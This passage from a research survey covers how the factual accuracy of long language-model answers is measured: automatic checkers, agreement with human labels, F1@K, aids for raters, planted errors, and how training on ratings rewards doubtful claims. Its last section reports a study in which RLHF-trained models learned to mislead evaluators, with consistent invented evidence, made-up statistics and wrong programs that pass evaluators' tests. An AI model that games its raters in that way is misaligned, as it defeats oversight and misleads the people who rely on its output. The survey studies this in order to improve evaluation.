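SAFE has done worse in later tests. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran several checkers on FaStFact-Bench, which *ElementCheck* (2026) describes as 400 long answers from five earlier benchmarks with human labels. They measured the share of unsupported claims that each checker wrongly passed. A checker could score zero on this measure by rejecting every claim, so the last column gives a more balanced score, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims.

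| Checker | Searches per answer | Unsupported claims passed | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 107 | 66% | 62 |
| VeriScore | 19 | 50% | 61 |
| FIRE (searches until it can decide) | 38 | 48% | 69 |
| FActScore | 36 | 47% | 65 |
| VeriFastScore (searches once per sentence) | 16 | 36% | 65 |
| EAVer | 3 | 36% | 74 |
| GPT-4.1 without search | 0 | 61% | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 without search | 0 | 42% | 72 |

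At its rate in this test, SAFE would catch only one or two of the four errors in the cholera answer. SAFE ran on GPT-4.1, yet GPT-4.1 did better when it read the whole answer and judged the claims from memory, so searching doesn't guarantee a better verdict. The rows aren't perfectly comparable, because Zheng and colleagues scored only the claims whose wording resembled a claim on the human list, and each checker splits answers differently.

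Zheng and colleagues' system, EAVer, saves searches by grouping claims about the same subject and looking up only the groups it is unsure of. Higher confidence did not always mean higher accuracy. On a second benchmark, its verdicts were right for 85% of high-confidence claims, 67% of medium-confidence ones and 80% of low-confidence ones. Zheng and colleagues think medium-confidence claims are deceptively familiar. For example, a search on whether Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922 finds pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922.

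SAFE made the opposite mistake when Huang and colleagues tested it on claims from research reports. It accepted only 41% of the supported claims, and its published scores imply that it accepted only about a fifth of the unsupported ones. Evidence for a scientific claim is often spread through a paper, so a search snippet rarely contains it, and SAFE tends to reject a claim when it finds no evidence. Its accuracy was 56%, and three similar checkers scored between 53% and 59%.

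Huang and colleagues' own checker retrieves whole documents and generates follow-up questions about each document. With the same underlying model, it reached 83% accuracy but cost $1.16 per claim, or about $46 for an answer with 40 claims. Checking related claims in groups of five lowered the cost to $0.30 per claim and the accuracy to 78%.

A checker can be too lenient on one kind of text and too strict on another. Before relying on it, an evaluator should test it on a sample of the answers it will check.

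### What agreement with people measures

OpenAI validated the web-connected grader behind its GPT-5 error rates by having people independently judge claims the grader had extracted. The grader and the people agreed on 75% of claims. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements by hand and found that the grader tended to correctly identify more factual errors than the people did.

The 75% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the claims were false. The grader found errors in 12.9% of GPT-4o's claims. If the sample had the same error rate, a grader that called every claim true would agree with perfect labels 87% of the time. So either OpenAI's sample contained unusually difficult claims, or the people, the grader or both made many mistakes. OpenAI doesn't report the make-up of the sample or how many disagreements it inspected. The test also couldn't reveal errors in claims the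 grader failed to extract.

Suppose the checker is right with probability g and the human labels are right with probability h, and their mistakes are independent. With only two possible labels, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = g × h + (1 − g) × (1 − h)

If a checker agrees with human labels 75% of the time, its accuracy depends on how accurate the labels are. The checker is 75% accurate if the labels are perfect, 81% if they are 90% accurate, 92% if they are 80% accurate, and 100% if they are 75% accurate. In Huang and colleagues' study, unaided specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden test claims correctly, so a perfect checker would have agreed with them on only 61% of those claims.

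The independence assumption may also fail. If a person and a model both rely on the same mistaken web page, their agreement will make both look more accurate than they are.

Rechecking the disagreements between a checker and the human labels, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind did, corrects some of the human mistakes. When Huang and colleagues did this for their checker on two older benchmarks, its estimated accuracy rose from 84.6% to 94.7% on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and from 82.0% to 93.0% on Factcheck-Bench, which draws on answers by language models. But this procedure can only raise a checker's score, because nobody rechecks the claims that the checker and the original label both got wrong. A fairer review would also recheck a random sample of the agreements.

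Amatya and colleagues tested VeriScore by having two of their team judge 300 claims without seeing its verdicts. VeriScore agreed with the pair's consensus on 84% of the claims, while the two researchers had originally agreed with each other on only 78%. Among the claims on which they had originally agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were.

About a third of its rejections were therefore mistakes, which matters most for models with low scores. In the same study, a small Llama model had a factual precision of 35% on biographies. If the audit's rates apply there, the corrected figure is 0.97 × 35 + 0.35 × 65, or about 57%. This estimate is rough because the audit was small and also covered other kinds of answers, but it shows that having a person recheck only the rejected claims can change a score considerably.

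Some disagreements between annotators have no right answer. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 50 claims on which their annotators had differed and attributed only 24% of the disagreements to annotators' mistakes. Most of the others came from ambiguous wording or different standards of strictness. For example, "City of Men is a TV series" is true of the series but not of the film with the same name. Another claim credited Ramesses III with establishing the stability of Egypt. Some annotators accepted it because he had defended the country against invaders, but others thought that defending Egypt wasn't the same as making it stable.

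Automatic checkers also disagree with each other. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) used two checkers to test whether Reddit comments supported 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers, the site's AI search tool. A small specialized model called MiniCheck flagged 28.8% of the claims as unsupported, and a general model judge flagged 11.0%. Only 8.7% were flagged by both. Both checkers found the highest rate of unsupported claims in answers about finance, so a comparison between topics may be more reliable than either checker's overall rate.

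### Precision, recall and F1@K

After checking each claim, the evaluator can compute factual precision, P = S/T, where T is the number of claims in the answer and S is the number that have support.

Because precision doesn't penalize omissions, Wei and colleagues combined it with a measure of how much the answer covers. *Factual recall up to K* compares the number of supported claims with a target, K, chosen by the evaluator:

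R = S/K, or 1 if S is larger than K

F1@K is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either of them is low:

F1@K = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

An answer with no supported claims scores 0.

Suppose K is 64. The cholera answer has 36 supported claims out of 40, so P is 0.90, R is 36/64, or 0.56, and F1@64 is 0.69. A shorter answer with 12 claims, all true, has a P of 1 but an R of 12/64, or 0.19. Its F1@64 is 0.32, less than half the cholera answer's score, even though the cholera answer has four errors.

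When S is at most K, the formula simplifies to 2S/(T + K). Adding a claim then raises the expected score whenever the claim's chance of having support is more than half the current score. For the cholera answer, that threshold is 35%, so adding a claim that is probably false can still raise the expected score. Adding 24 claims, half of them false, would raise the score from 0.69 to 0.75 while increasing the number of errors from 4 to 16. Once the answer has K supported claims, R stays at 1 and further claims raise the score only if they raise precision.

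F1@K therefore rewards length much as human raters do, at least up to the target. How strongly it does so depends on K:

| K | 40 claims, 4 false | 12 claims, none false |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 64 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.21 |

No value of K is correct for every question, and scores computed with different values of K aren't comparable. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in the answers, so the score of one answer depends on the others in the comparison. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the group of models, and so the median, could shift F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers.

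R is also only a loose measure of recall, because it counts supported claims whether or not they are the ones the reader needed. An answer with 64 true claims about John Snow's childhood would score 1.00 on a question about how the outbreak ended. When Amatya and colleagues removed claims that were true but irrelevant, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on other requests for facts. These drops are upper limits, since the model that judged relevance was often wrong about the claims it removed. For its LongFact and biography tests, OpenAI had o3 list only the claims relevant to the prompt.

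FactRBench, the benchmark Liu and colleagues published with their claim splitter, VERIFACT, measures recall against a list of reference facts for each question, so an answer gets credit for including the right facts and not simply for having many. This works only when the list can be reasonably complete, so the benchmark leaves out questions like "What are the top-10 restaurants in Tokyo?", which have many acceptable answers.

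Small differences in any of these scores may be noise. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. Scores can also depend on how answers with no claims are counted. One model in their study wrote replies so short that most had none, and its precision was 10% if those replies counted as zero and 78% if they were left out.

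### Severity and errors per answer

These formulas all treat the cholera answer's false explanation of how the outbreak ended the same as its wrong death toll. An evaluator can instead weight each claim and divide the weight of the supported claims by the total weight. Suppose ten of the 40 claims directly answer the question and count four times as much as the other 30, for a total weight of 70. The causal error has a weight of 4 and the three minor errors have a weight of 1 each, so weighted precision is 63/70, or 90%.

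The weighted score is the same as the unweighted score, 90%, because the weights also increase the credit for the nine important claims that are true. Weighting does change how much each correction raises the score. Fixing the causal error would raise it to 96%, but fixing the death toll would raise it only to 91%. But choosing the weights requires judgment, and someone who sees only "90%" can't tell whether the answer contains a serious error.

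OpenAI reports a simpler figure for ChatGPT, the share of answers with at least one major error. This is closer to what a user wants to know, but an answer with one major error counts the same as an answer with five.

The simplest way to report the results is to count supported claims and errors. For the cholera answer, the report would be "36 claims supported, one major error, three minor errors". Adding trivial true claims raises precision but doesn't reduce the number of errors. The number of errors alone favors short answers, so the report also needs the number of supported claims. Evaluators can then compare two answers without a formula that sets in advance how many true claims make up for a false one.

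### Harder prompts

LongFact is now too easy to separate the best models. With web access, GPT-5 Thinking got fewer than 1% of its claims wrong on LongFact's prompts. *FACTORY* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) found faults in those prompts, which no person had verified. One asks "Who is Emilia Chico?", although no well-known person has that name. Another asks about the role of the United States in the Treaty of Tordesillas, which Spain and Portugal signed in 1494. In *FactBench*, 16% of the hardest prompts contain words such as "best" or "top" that ask for an opinion, so the checker may find no evidence for a reasonable answer.

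To build FACTORY, Chen and colleagues had models write questions about subjects from Wikipedia and kept those on which Meta's Llama models scored below 60% precision. People then edited or rejected any question that was ambiguous, unanswerable or likely to have a different answer later. This left 10,156 prompts, such as one about the football coach Benni McCarthy's first seasons at Cape Town City and the team's results in league and cup.

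Six models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, each received 20 relevant passages per prompt. Human annotators then checked the claims in 100 sentences from each model, spending about 12 minutes on each sentence. Typical precision was about 90% on LongFact, 85% on FactBench's hard prompts, 75% on FACTORY and 60% on 421 especially hard FACTORY prompts.

The remaining 40% of claims includes both false claims and claims for which the annotators found no evidence either way. The 60% also partly reflects how Chen and colleagues selected the 421 prompts, which they chose because some of the tested Claude and GPT models had scored around 50% on them. The result is good evidence that these models had large gaps in their knowledge, but it isn't an estimate of how often they were wrong in ordinary use. Newer models would probably do better.

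Chen and colleagues also tested what made the prompts hard. They replaced 100 of the hard prompts with general questions about each name mentioned, such as a request for information about Benni McCarthy. Without access to documents, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were more accurate on these than on the originals, but the questions were still harder than those in older benchmarks. The models therefore lacked basic knowledge of some subjects, and the demand for specific details reduced their accuracy further.

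For research reports, Huang and colleagues built DeepFact-Bench from 944 claims in 20 reports. Excluding planted errors, 27% of the claims in its test set lacked support, but the researchers had deliberately sampled important and risky claims. The labels can be revised. When a checker's verdict differs from a label, an auditor reviews the checker's evidence before the checker is scored. The first three rounds of auditing took about a third of the experts' time, and the whole benchmark took more than 400 hours, or about 25 minutes per claim.

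## Helping raters find more of the errors

Raters find the most errors when they must judge each claim and have the evidence in front of them. This is slow, so researchers have also tried giving raters highlighted passages, model-written criticism or the judgment of expert colleagues. Help that includes a verdict saves the most time, but it can lead raters to accept errors they would have caught alone.

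### Judging clause by clause

In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) compared two ways of judging whether a summary is faithful to its source. In one, a rater scores the whole summary. In the other, a rater marks each clause as faithful or not, and the score is the share of faithful clauses. They gathered three judgments of each kind on 120 summaries of science-fiction stories and biomedical articles. For the story summaries, the standard deviation between raters on a 100-point scale was 18.5 points when they scored the whole summary and 6.8 when they marked each clause. For one set of biomedical summaries, it fell from 11.8 to 7.3.

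Closer agreement doesn't prove that raters found more errors, since raters who all miss the same error still agree. Agreement can also rise because an average of many yes-or-no verdicts tends to be steadier than a single score on a scale that each rater uses differently.

In a second, more direct test from the same study, Krishna and colleagues changed a name or reversed the meaning in 50 clauses and left 50 others alone. Raters who had the source text judged 93% of the 100 clauses correctly, taking a median of 41 seconds per clause. Even if all their mistakes were missed errors, they would have caught 86% of the altered clauses.

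The detection rate in the *LongEval* test is about four times that of Cecil and Freedman's readers, who also judged answers part by part. But those readers had to find their own evidence, and one section could contain several claims. Also, half of the clauses in the *LongEval* test were wrong, which makes people more willing to object. Dividing up the text probably helps little unless raters also check each part.

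In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, marking errors took workers about four times as long per answer as stating preferences. Both tasks took about six minutes per question, but workers marked errors in only one answer and compared four. They agreed more on each category of error than on which answer was better, though, which the paper attributes to more concrete definitions.

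Raters can save time by judging a random sample of the clauses. When Krishna and colleagues used half of the verdicts, the ranking of summaries stayed close to the ranking from all of them (a correlation of 0.78 to 0.89), but the standard deviation between raters rose by 30–40%. They warn that this may work less well for texts with few errors. If a rater checks a random 20 of the cholera answer's 40 claims, the sample will contain two of the four errors on average. If the answer had only one error, the sample would miss it half the time.

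### What experts add

Experts are expensive, and their knowledge doesn't replace looking things up. Cecil and Freedman paid more than four times as much for an hour of a doctor's time as for an hour of fact-checking, yet the medical professionals who could work from memory found fewer errors than students who had to consult a source. The specialists in Huang and colleagues' study also became reliable only after reviewing evidence.

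Careful recruitment doesn't guarantee agreement either. Sachdeva and colleagues tried out their experts on ten questions per field and kept three people in each. But the experts' agreement about which answer was better averaged only 0.36, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Experts help most when someone has to interpret the evidence, as with the claim about Rocky Mountain spotted fever that a fact-checker rejected and a doctor recognized. An evaluator with a limited budget could therefore have fact-checkers review the claims first and send experts only those that remain unsettled.

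### Evidence with and without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested what an AI assistant should show raters. They used 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. The assistant checked each sentence 50 times, each time searching the web, quoting evidence, explaining its reasoning and giving a verdict. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that reached the most common verdict.

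The researchers focused on the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower. The assistant was right about 60.5% of these, and unaided raters were right about 69.3%. Separate groups of raters then saw different parts of the assistant's output. Seeing search results with quoted evidence raised raters' accuracy to 73.3%, and no other version improved it significantly.

The reason is that the effect of the help depended on whether the assistant's own verdict on a sentence was right. Where it was right, quotations alone raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. Where it was wrong, raters who saw only the quotations did about as well (64.0%) as unaided raters (61.5%). Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to 86% where the assistant was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided ones where it was wrong.

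Jain and colleagues got the best results by accepting the assistant's verdicts when the assistant was confident and sending raters the remaining 15% of sentences, along with quotations. With several raters voting on each of those sentences, 91.3% of all verdicts were correct, compared with 87.7% for the assistant alone. These figures count correct verdicts on both true and false sentences, so they aren't detection rates.

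Quotations no longer helped measurably once raters had more experience. In a later round with the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, and showing the assistant's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now lowered accuracy. Practice may therefore help raters as much as a good aid does, although some of the gain could come from weaker raters dropping out.

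People who always work with an AI may not improve in this way. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), 67 people judged whether news items were real and discussed them with an AI system over a month. Their accuracy was 21% higher with the AI's help, but by the fourth week their unaided accuracy on new items had fallen by 15.3%. Judging news items is a different task from checking a long answer, so raters might not lose the same amount of skill, but the result is a reason to keep testing them without help.

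*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) measured how a model's explanations affect whether people catch planted errors. In the study, 162 people checked details that an AI had extracted from articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place. On average, 30% of the details were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third had a model's explanation.

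The published results don't include exact detection rates, but they imply them. If d is the detection rate and 30% of answers are wrong, accuracy minus the share of answers people accepted equals 0.3 × (2d − 1). Solving for d gives these estimates:

| What people had | Errors caught | Correct answers rejected | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 74% | 9% | 46 |
| Three matching paragraphs | 81% | 16% | 33 |
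| A model's explanation | 41% | 2% | 25 |

The explanations cut both the time taken and the detection rate by almost half. The drop in detection isn't visible in overall accuracy, which was between 81% and 86% in all three groups. This is because people with explanations accepted nearly every answer, and most answers were correct.

This setup was close to a worst case for explanations, because Irons and colleagues prompted the model to justify each answer but told participants that a different AI would check it. Even so, the model sometimes objected to a wrong answer. An assistant prompted to look for errors would probably do less harm.

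Showing people three paragraphs of the article seems to be the best compromise, but that isn't enough to check every claim. When an answer was a list or a summary, people with the full article were the most accurate, though their lead over people with three paragraphs was not statistically significant. A short extract can leave out what someone needs to check a broad statement.

Highlighting the relevant sentences in a long source also did little to help raters in the *LongEval* tests. Raters were right 92% of the time with automatic highlights and 93% without them, and the highlights made them slightly slower overall. The highlights saved time only on the first few clauses, before raters knew the source. Raters also found them less useful when a clause had no support. This is a basic limitation of highlighting, because an invented claim may have no passage in the source to highlight.

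People don't always check an answer when they have a way to. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had 477 people ask a supposed health assistant a question, and it replied with misinformation. Some people had no verification option, some saw a small warning icon, some had to click a verification button and some could choose whether to click it. According to McVerry, nearly half of those given the choice checked. The warning icon alone didn't lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked the button.

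The experiment measured how credible people found the information, not whether they could pick out a false claim, so it doesn't give a detection rate. Because everyone received misinformation, a tool that made people suspicious of all answers would have looked just as successful. People who choose to click may also be more sceptical to begin with. The result is still a good reason not to rely on a warning label.

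### Highlighting doubtful passages

Highlighting can direct a rater's attention to the claims a model is least sure of. An early experiment in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) suggested that this works when the highlight falls on a real error. An AI search tool reported an implausibly small cargo space for a large SUV. Few people asked a follow-up question about the figure when it had no highlight, but more did when color marked it as uncertain.

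Later results are less encouraging. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. One version highlighted words in red, with darker shades for words the model had assigned a lower probability when generating them. People who saw this version agreed with the AI 73% of the time, compared with 67% for those who saw no uncertainty information, but the two groups' accuracy was practically the same (65% and 66%).

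Another version split the answer into reasoning steps and gave an uncertainty score for each. People opened links on 32% of questions with this version, compared with 56% without it, and ran fewer web searches. They replaced some of their own checking with the scores and were no more accurate.

The scores may have been poor. Models often assign high probability to wrong statements, and Villavicencio and colleagues chose not to limit the test to answers with reliable scores. A word's probability also reflects the choice of wording, so a model may split its probability between "doctor" and "physician" and then assign a high probability to a false date.

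Highlighting errors can fail to help raters catch more of them if the highlights miss too many. Suppose raters catch 20% of errors without highlights. With highlights, they catch 60% of the highlighted errors but only 10% of the others, because they stop checking plain text. If the highlights cover half of the errors, raters catch 35% overall. If the highlights cover only a fifth, raters catch 20%, the same as without highlights. An evaluator should therefore measure what share of errors the highlights cover before showing the highlights to raters.

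### Critiques written by a model

A critique names a specific problem and explains it, so a rater can judge the objection instead of having to discover the error. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) tested whether critiques help raters find flaws in short summaries. Raters worked with or without up to eight critiques from a model. On summaries written to contain a hard-to-spot flaw, they found it 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. The critiques barely changed how long raters took.

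The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of raters' criticisms valid when raters had help and 73% when they didn't. But raters with help made more criticisms, so the average number of invalid ones per summary rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. Raters edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted. Across all the summaries, most of the extra criticisms were about missing content, and criticisms of inaccuracies increased less.

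Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to criticize computer code. It caught far more planted bugs than contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review, but it also reported more imaginary or trivial problems. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT wrote reviews about as thorough as its own and reported fewer of these problems than it did alone. They often deleted its comments but less often added new ones, which suggests that they spent much of their effort reviewing what it had written.

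McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called "flawless". Most of these answers did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person read the critique and decided in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who worked without critiques lowered the ratings of "flawless" answers by that much only 6% of the time.

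This comparison probably overstates how much critiques help. The 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, and those were probably worse than average. Some raters may also have believed a wrong critique. Even so, the test makes it likely that training data contain many errors that a second unaided reading would not find.

Newer experiments confirm that persuasion is a serious risk. When the AI was wrong, its explanations misled people in Irons and colleagues' study, and its reasoning misled them in Jain and colleagues' study. Jain and colleagues also tried showing arguments for both verdicts. This stopped raters from adopting the AI's errors, but it didn't make them more accurate than unaided raters.

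An evaluator can reduce the risk by asking raters for a verdict before they see the critique. Jain and colleagues cite research in which this made people rely less on an AI's advice. The doctors in Cecil and Freedman's study worked in this order, so the researchers could count how many verdicts changed after the doctors read the comments. If a critic quotes its source, the rater can also check the quotation and not just the critic's argument.

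### Planting errors to test the raters

An evaluator can test any of these methods by planting errors. They take answers that checkers have already verified, change one claim in each, record its location, and mix the answers into the raters' ordinary work. The detection rate is the share of planted errors that raters flag. The evaluator also includes unchanged verified answers to measure the false alarm rate. If raters find 20 of 100 planted errors, the 95% interval for the detection rate is about 12% to 28%.

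*EduPanel* (2026) used planted errors to test experts reviewing an AI's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the planted wrong ratings and objected to 10% of the correct ones. They caught 29% of the ratings that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off, so the result of such a test depends heavily on the size of the planted errors.

Noticing an error also had little effect on the experts' own ratings. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. Evaluators therefore need to record raters' comments as well, because final scores alone could suggest that raters noticed fewer errors than they did.

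Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. If someone changes the cholera outbreak's date in one sentence and forgets to change it in another, the answer contradicts itself. People also tend to alter facts that are easy to look up, whereas models make many of their mistakes on obscure subjects with few sources. And natural errors can repeat popular misconceptions that raters share, such as that removing the pump handle ended the outbreak. A model judge in the test on Japanese newspaper articles also did much better on planted errors than on real ones.

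Careful editing removes some of these clues. Krishna and colleagues adjusted the surrounding text so their altered summaries stayed consistent. Irons and colleagues matched the wrong answers to the correct ones in format and level of detail.

Planted errors can also be harder for people to spot than natural ones, as McAleese and colleagues found when they asked contractors to insert bugs that a critic missed at least once in three attempts. But a rater had already caught all the natural bugs in the study, so the comparison left out the natural errors that are hardest to notice.

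If raters miss many of the errors planted in a realistic test, that is strong evidence that the rating process misses real errors too. Catching most of them is weaker evidence that the process works. The planted errors should be rare enough that raters don't come to expect them, and the evaluator has to remove the altered answers before anyone uses the ratings for training.

### Dividing 100 rater hours

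Suppose an evaluator has 100 rater hours to find out which of two models makes fewer errors. Each answer contains 40 claims. Model A gets four wrong on average and model B gets five wrong, but B writes more persuasively. Raters who read quickly notice 20% of A's errors and only 14% of B's. Reading an answer quickly and flagging suspected errors takes three minutes. Checking a single claim against evidence also takes three minutes, and these checks catch 90% of errors. For simplicity, there are no false alarms.

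If raters spend all 100 hours on quick readings, they can read 1,000 answers from each model. They will flag about 0.8 errors per answer for A and 0.7 for B, so the evaluator will choose the worse model more than 99% of the time. More quick readings make this wrong choice more likely, because they don't change which errors raters notice.

If all the hours go to claim checks, raters can check 1,000 claims from each model. They will find errors in about 9% of A's claims and 11% of B's. If errors are independent, the evaluator will correctly choose A about 95% of the time. Since errors can cluster within answers, checking ten claims in each of 100 answers per model is safer than checking all 40 claims in each of 25 answers.

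A mixed plan gives up little of this accuracy:

| Task | Hours | Amount of work |
|---|---|---|
| Claim checks | 70 | 1,400 claims, ten from each of 140 answers |
| Quick ratings | 20 | 400 answers |
| Quick ratings with planted errors | 10 | 200 answers, each with one planted error |

With 700 claim checks per model, the evaluator still chooses A about 92% of the time. The 400 quick ratings cover clarity and completeness, which claim checks don't measure. If the planted errors are as hard to notice as natural ones, raters will find about 20 of the 100 planted in A's answers and 14 of the 100 planted in B's. That difference is too small to prove that B's style hides errors, but both rates are so low that the quick ratings shouldn't be used to decide which model is more accurate.

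The best split is very different if the evaluator only wants to collect examples of errors. In 100 hours, quick readers could cover 2,000 of A's answers, which contain about 8,000 errors, and flag 1,600 of them. In the same time, claim checks on 50 complete answers would find 180. The 20% detection rate may be too high for a three-minute reading, since most of Cecil and Freedman's readers had to consult a source, but quick reading would still find more errors than claim checks at a rate of 3%. Most of the errors found by quick reading would be easy to notice, and someone would also have to weed out the false alarms.

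## Training a model on the ratings

If raters give credit for detail but miss most errors, training on their ratings can reward a model for adding claims that are quite likely to be false. A calculation shows when this happens. Experiments have tested parts of this calculation, mostly on small models from 2023 and 2024.

### When a doubtful claim pays

Suppose a model could add one more claim to an answer. The added detail raises the rating by a. If the claim is false and the rater notices, the rating falls by b. If p is the probability that the claim is false and d is the rater's detection rate, the expected gain is:

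gain = a − p × d × b

Adding the claim raises the average rating whenever p is below a / (d × b). As an illustration, let a be 0.1 and b be 1, so that a noticed error lowers the rating ten times as much as a detail raises it, as in the earlier comparison of two cholera answers. If raters notice every error, adding the claim raises the average rating only when p is below 10%. If they notice a fifth of errors, the threshold rises to 50%. A claim with a 30% chance of being false would therefore lower the rating by 0.2 on average if raters notice every error, but raise it by 0.04 if they notice a fifth.

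Poor detection distorts the incentive only for claims with a 10% to 50% chance of being wrong. Below that range, a rater who catches every error would also reward the extra claim, and above it, even a rater with poor detection would not. The problem is therefore worst on subjects where a model has only partly learned many of the facts.

A developer could try to compensate for missed errors with a larger penalty. If b is 5, a rater who notices a fifth of errors gives the same 10% limit as a perfect rater with the smaller penalty. But this works only if all errors are equally easy to notice. Suppose raters notice a wrong scientist's name 65% of the time and a false cause 5% of the time. The limit is then 3% for names and 40% for causes, so the model would become too cautious about names and still not be cautious enough about causes.

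The formula leaves out several factors. The credit for detail probably shrinks as an answer gets longer, one noticed error can make a rater distrust the rest of the answer, and raters sometimes object to true claims. To respond to the incentive on each claim, a model also needs some internal estimate of p. The ratings reach the model through a reward model, which may exaggerate or blur raters' preferences, and its output is combined with any other rewards the developer uses.

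### Longer answers

The best early evidence on the credit for detail comes from Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences: people's choices between WebGPT answers, upvotes on technical forums, and machine-generated preferences between conversational replies. On the WebGPT questions, training increased the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens.

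To measure how much of the increase in reward came from length, "A Long Way to Go" compared answers from before and after training in the same 20-token length band. Improvement within the bands accounted for only 2% of the gain on WebGPT questions, 27% on conversations and 53% on technical questions, where answers were already close to the maximum length.

The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for approaching a target length. On WebGPT questions, model judges preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% after training with the reward model. The answers from length-only training averaged 118 tokens. Picking the longest of eight answers from the original model gave a higher average of 141 tokens but a win rate of only 48%, so the length-only training must have changed something besides length.

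The reward model also exaggerated people's mild preference for longer answers. People had chosen the longer WebGPT answer only 55.7% of the time, but the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the data for length, that correlation disappeared, but the model's accuracy at predicting people's choices fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, little better than guessing. In the formula's terms, training can act on a larger a than the raters' choices reflect. The study did not check whether any of the added text was true.

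### More errors per answer

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, did count supported and unsupported claims. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 answers written by people, then had the model score its own answers and trained it to favor the ones with high scores. A GPT-4 judge preferred the result to the earlier version 73% of the time. FActScore's automatic checker found these changes:

| Prompts | Factual precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer |
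|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 44.7% → 42.3% | 21.1 → 24.6 | 26.8 → 35.0 |
| Users' factual requests | 38.6% → 41.6% | 16.7 → 22.9 | 29.0 → 34.6 |
| Other knowledge questions | 54.4% → 52.9% | 21.2 → 28.1 | 25.8 → 26.8 |

After training, answers contained more unsupported claims on all three sets, including the one where precision rose. Unsupported claims made up 70% of the net increase in claims in biographies, compared with 13% on the last set. Training added detail in all three, and the harm probably depended on how much the model knew about the subject.

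Because a model supplied the scores, the experiment doesn't show what effect human ratings would have had. Meta's own chat version of Llama 2, which learned from human preferences, made 43.6 unsupported and 23.4 supported claims per biography. But Meta trained it on different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the ratings.

Training can also cause errors even when raters play no part. Fine-tuning on the human-written answers had already cut precision in biographies from 53.1% to 44.7%. Lin and colleagues think the model learned to state things it was unsure of because those answers contained facts it didn't know. In a pilot study, they trained a smaller model to prefer biographies written using retrieved documents over its own. The biographies written with retrieval were more accurate, but the model's precision fell from 35.7% to 23.5%.

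Reasoning models are another example. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) measured an average precision of 44.7% for DeepSeek-R1 and 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without long reasoning. They suspect the cause was training that targeted mathematics and coding but not factual accuracy. A rise in errors after training is therefore, by itself, only weak evidence of careless ratings.

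### Wrong answers that more people approve

The formula treats the detection rate as fixed, but training may lower it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes with the passage to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests.

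The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models, one built from human judgments of similar arguments and the other from Chatbot Arena votes. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests, which imitated how the students checked programs. Evaluators then judged outputs for 250 questions per task without knowing whether each came from before or after training.

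| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs hardly changed. Wen and colleagues calculated the last two columns only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the result. In the first row, the evaluators' detection rate for wrong answers fell from 59% to 35%. If a rater's detection rate for false claims fell by the same amount, the limit in the illustration would rise from 17% to 29%, and further training would reward even more doubtful claims.

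The evaluators were as diligent after training as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times and spent slightly longer on the programs from after training. But the wrong answers had become harder to catch. Before training, the reading model's invented evidence was sometimes nonsensical, and some of its arguments switched from defending one answer to defending the other. Afterwards its arguments were consistent, and one cited made-up economic statistics that an evaluator found convincing. Wrong programs became harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote, whereas earlier ones had typically failed the first.

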